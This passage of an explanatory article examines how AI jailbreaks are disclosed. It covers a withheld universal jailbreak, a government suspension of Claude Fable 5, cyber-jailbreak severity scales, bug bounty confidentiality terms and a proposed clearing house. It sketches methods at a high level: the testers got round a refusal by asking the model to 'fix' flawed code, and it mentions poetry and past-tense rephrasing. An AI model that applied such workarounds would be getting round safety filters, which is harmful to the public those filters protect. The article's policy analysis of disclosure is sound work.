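Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, responded to the study, according to La Gaceta's *La poesía puede hackear la IA*. She said the company was taking a systematic approach with several layers of protection and updating its safeguards to detect harmful intent behind artistic language. She made a general promise and announced no fix for poems. Google could have done the same work after a private report, though perhaps with less urgency.

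### Pliny's unreleased jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who had released Godmode two years earlier, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and said he was withholding it for a disclosure period. He also doubted that releasing it would make the world more dangerous. It isn't clear whether he has since released it, or whether any developer has fixed the weakness.

He can doubt the danger and still reasonably wait, because a delay has little downside for him if he is right and might prevent some harm if he is wrong. But a delay helps only if the developer has the details and uses the time. Outsiders also can't check that the jailbreak is universal while it stays private, so the claim is very weak evidence about how safe the model is.

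The Indian Express reports that some people keep new jailbreaks private for the opposite reason, so that AI companies won't fix them. This keeps the technique from the public but lets whoever has it continue using it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, in response to a reported jailbreak that nobody had published, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Willison, who was running a script to check, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 that evening.

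In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details. The company understood that someone had shown officials how to jailbreak Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

An outside expert largely agreed with Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the problem down. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first programme to reward people who report bugs, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and said she wasn't paid for it. The testers had given Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The testers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary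 defensive work and thought Anthropic couldn't prevent it without making the model worse at repairing software.

The testers got past a refusal but may not have obtained anything dangerous. The case also shows that reporting a jailbreak privately can have large effects when the recipient and the developer disagree about how serious it is.

Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again worldwide and published a list of cybersecurity uses its filters are and aren't meant to block. It also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They say the programme doesn't pay, but *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026),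 a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls it a bug bounty, which usually implies a reward.

In October Anthropic also made it easier for approved security professionals to do the kind of work that Moussouris had defended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes 50 trials of simulated cyber operations with Claude Opus 5.5. For users without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt. The model completed four with the access given to defenders, and 34 with the access given to teams that carry out authorised attacks. People who qualify have less need of a jailbreak, but the higher level of access isn't open to individual researchers, who are the most likely to be working outside an official programme.

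### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with the new programme. According to El lado del mal, the scale takes into account how widely known a jailbreak is, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and how many new capabilities it unlocks.

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each rated from 0 to 3.

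| Component | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

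On this scale, publishing a jailbreak can make it more serious. If a specialist has to spend a fortune on computing to find one, it rates 0 for ease of discovery. If the specialist then posts it in full, anyone can look it up and the rating rises to 3. Releasing a program that runs it automatically could also raise its rating for ease of deployment. Describing the idea without the prompts would probably leave both ratings in between, depending on how much work the reader still had to do.

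Publication doesn't change the capability gain, which the Forum treats as the most important component and uses to limit the others. For example, a jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little capability, because criminals already sell that service. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would have a capability gain of 0.

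This component comes close to measuring counterfactual uplift, but it compares a jailbreak with the best tools available to anyone. A reader who doesn't know about those tools or how to buy them could gain a lot from a jailbreak that scores 0. The Forum warns that a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless.

The scale is still a draft and covers only cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scale before then. Business Standard notes that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so these companies are helping to decide which failures of their own models count as serious. 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme, uses its own scoring system and says it receives hundreds of reports a month.

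### Confidentiality agreements and posts on X

Some AI companies pay people to report jailbreaks privately. In *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept the company's judgement of how serious the jailbreak is.

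They accept that some secrecy is necessary until a jailbreak is fixed, but object to secrecy with no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after it is fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. It isn't clear whether a participant whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may warn that company.

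Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this leaves people who find jailbreaks with two bad options. They can keep their findings secret indefinitely or, as many do, post them on X. If that is right, strict confidentiality terms could expose hobbyists to more working jailbreaks, the opposite of what the companies want. This is plausible, particularly for people who value credit as much as the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't count the posts or show that the people who posted had turned down an agreement. They do quote someone on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology programme but thought that signing was "a lot to ask".

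Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Their complaints still have weight because some come from trying to use the existing reporting channels. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them, though the two have no direct evidence that this happened at xAI.

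Google doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right answer to jailbreaks, because it sees them as a long-term problem. It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A thumbs-down button lets users label an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. A form for reporting illegal content warns users that Google may not act. Neither tool has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, as opposed to reporting a single bad answer. Even if a full solution is a long way off, Google needs to know about a jailbreak before it can block it.

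### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to limit what their confidentiality agreements cover, publish their grading rules, accept reports all year, and share jailbreaks with one another. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would grade it and tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would get a limited period to fix it. The researcher could then publish with credit and collect a reward funded by the companies.

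Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988 and publishes advisories once there are fixes. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and companies don't have to respond to its reports.

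A clearing house would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because researchers now have to find a contact at each company. It might also have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing about a report that few people had seen. An independent grade wouldn't have bound the government, but both sides could have based their arguments on it.

The proposal has weaknesses too. A collection of the most powerful unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. The proposal also relies on developers being able to fix the problem before the time limit runs out. If they can only block the reported wording, a detailed paper could still help readers find other wording that works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly allow for this by suggesting that researchers describe their findings at a high level and leave out full prompts and harmful answers. But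 a high-level description of a technique such as past-tense rephrasing is all a reader needs to use it.

Disclosure deadlines for ordinary software flaws are getting shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports a policy that Anthropic announced on 16 November. When Claude finds a serious flaw in another organisation's software, Anthropic will give that organisation 30 days to fix it before making it public, down from 90, for flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic reasons that someone using another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so a long silence protects fewer people than it used to.

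The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic, but the same reasoning applies to them if independent rediscovery is common. A longer wait may be reasonable for jailbreaks because they are harder to fix completely. That doesn't justify Anthropic's rule for weapons-related jailbreaks, which sets no date after which researchers may discuss them.
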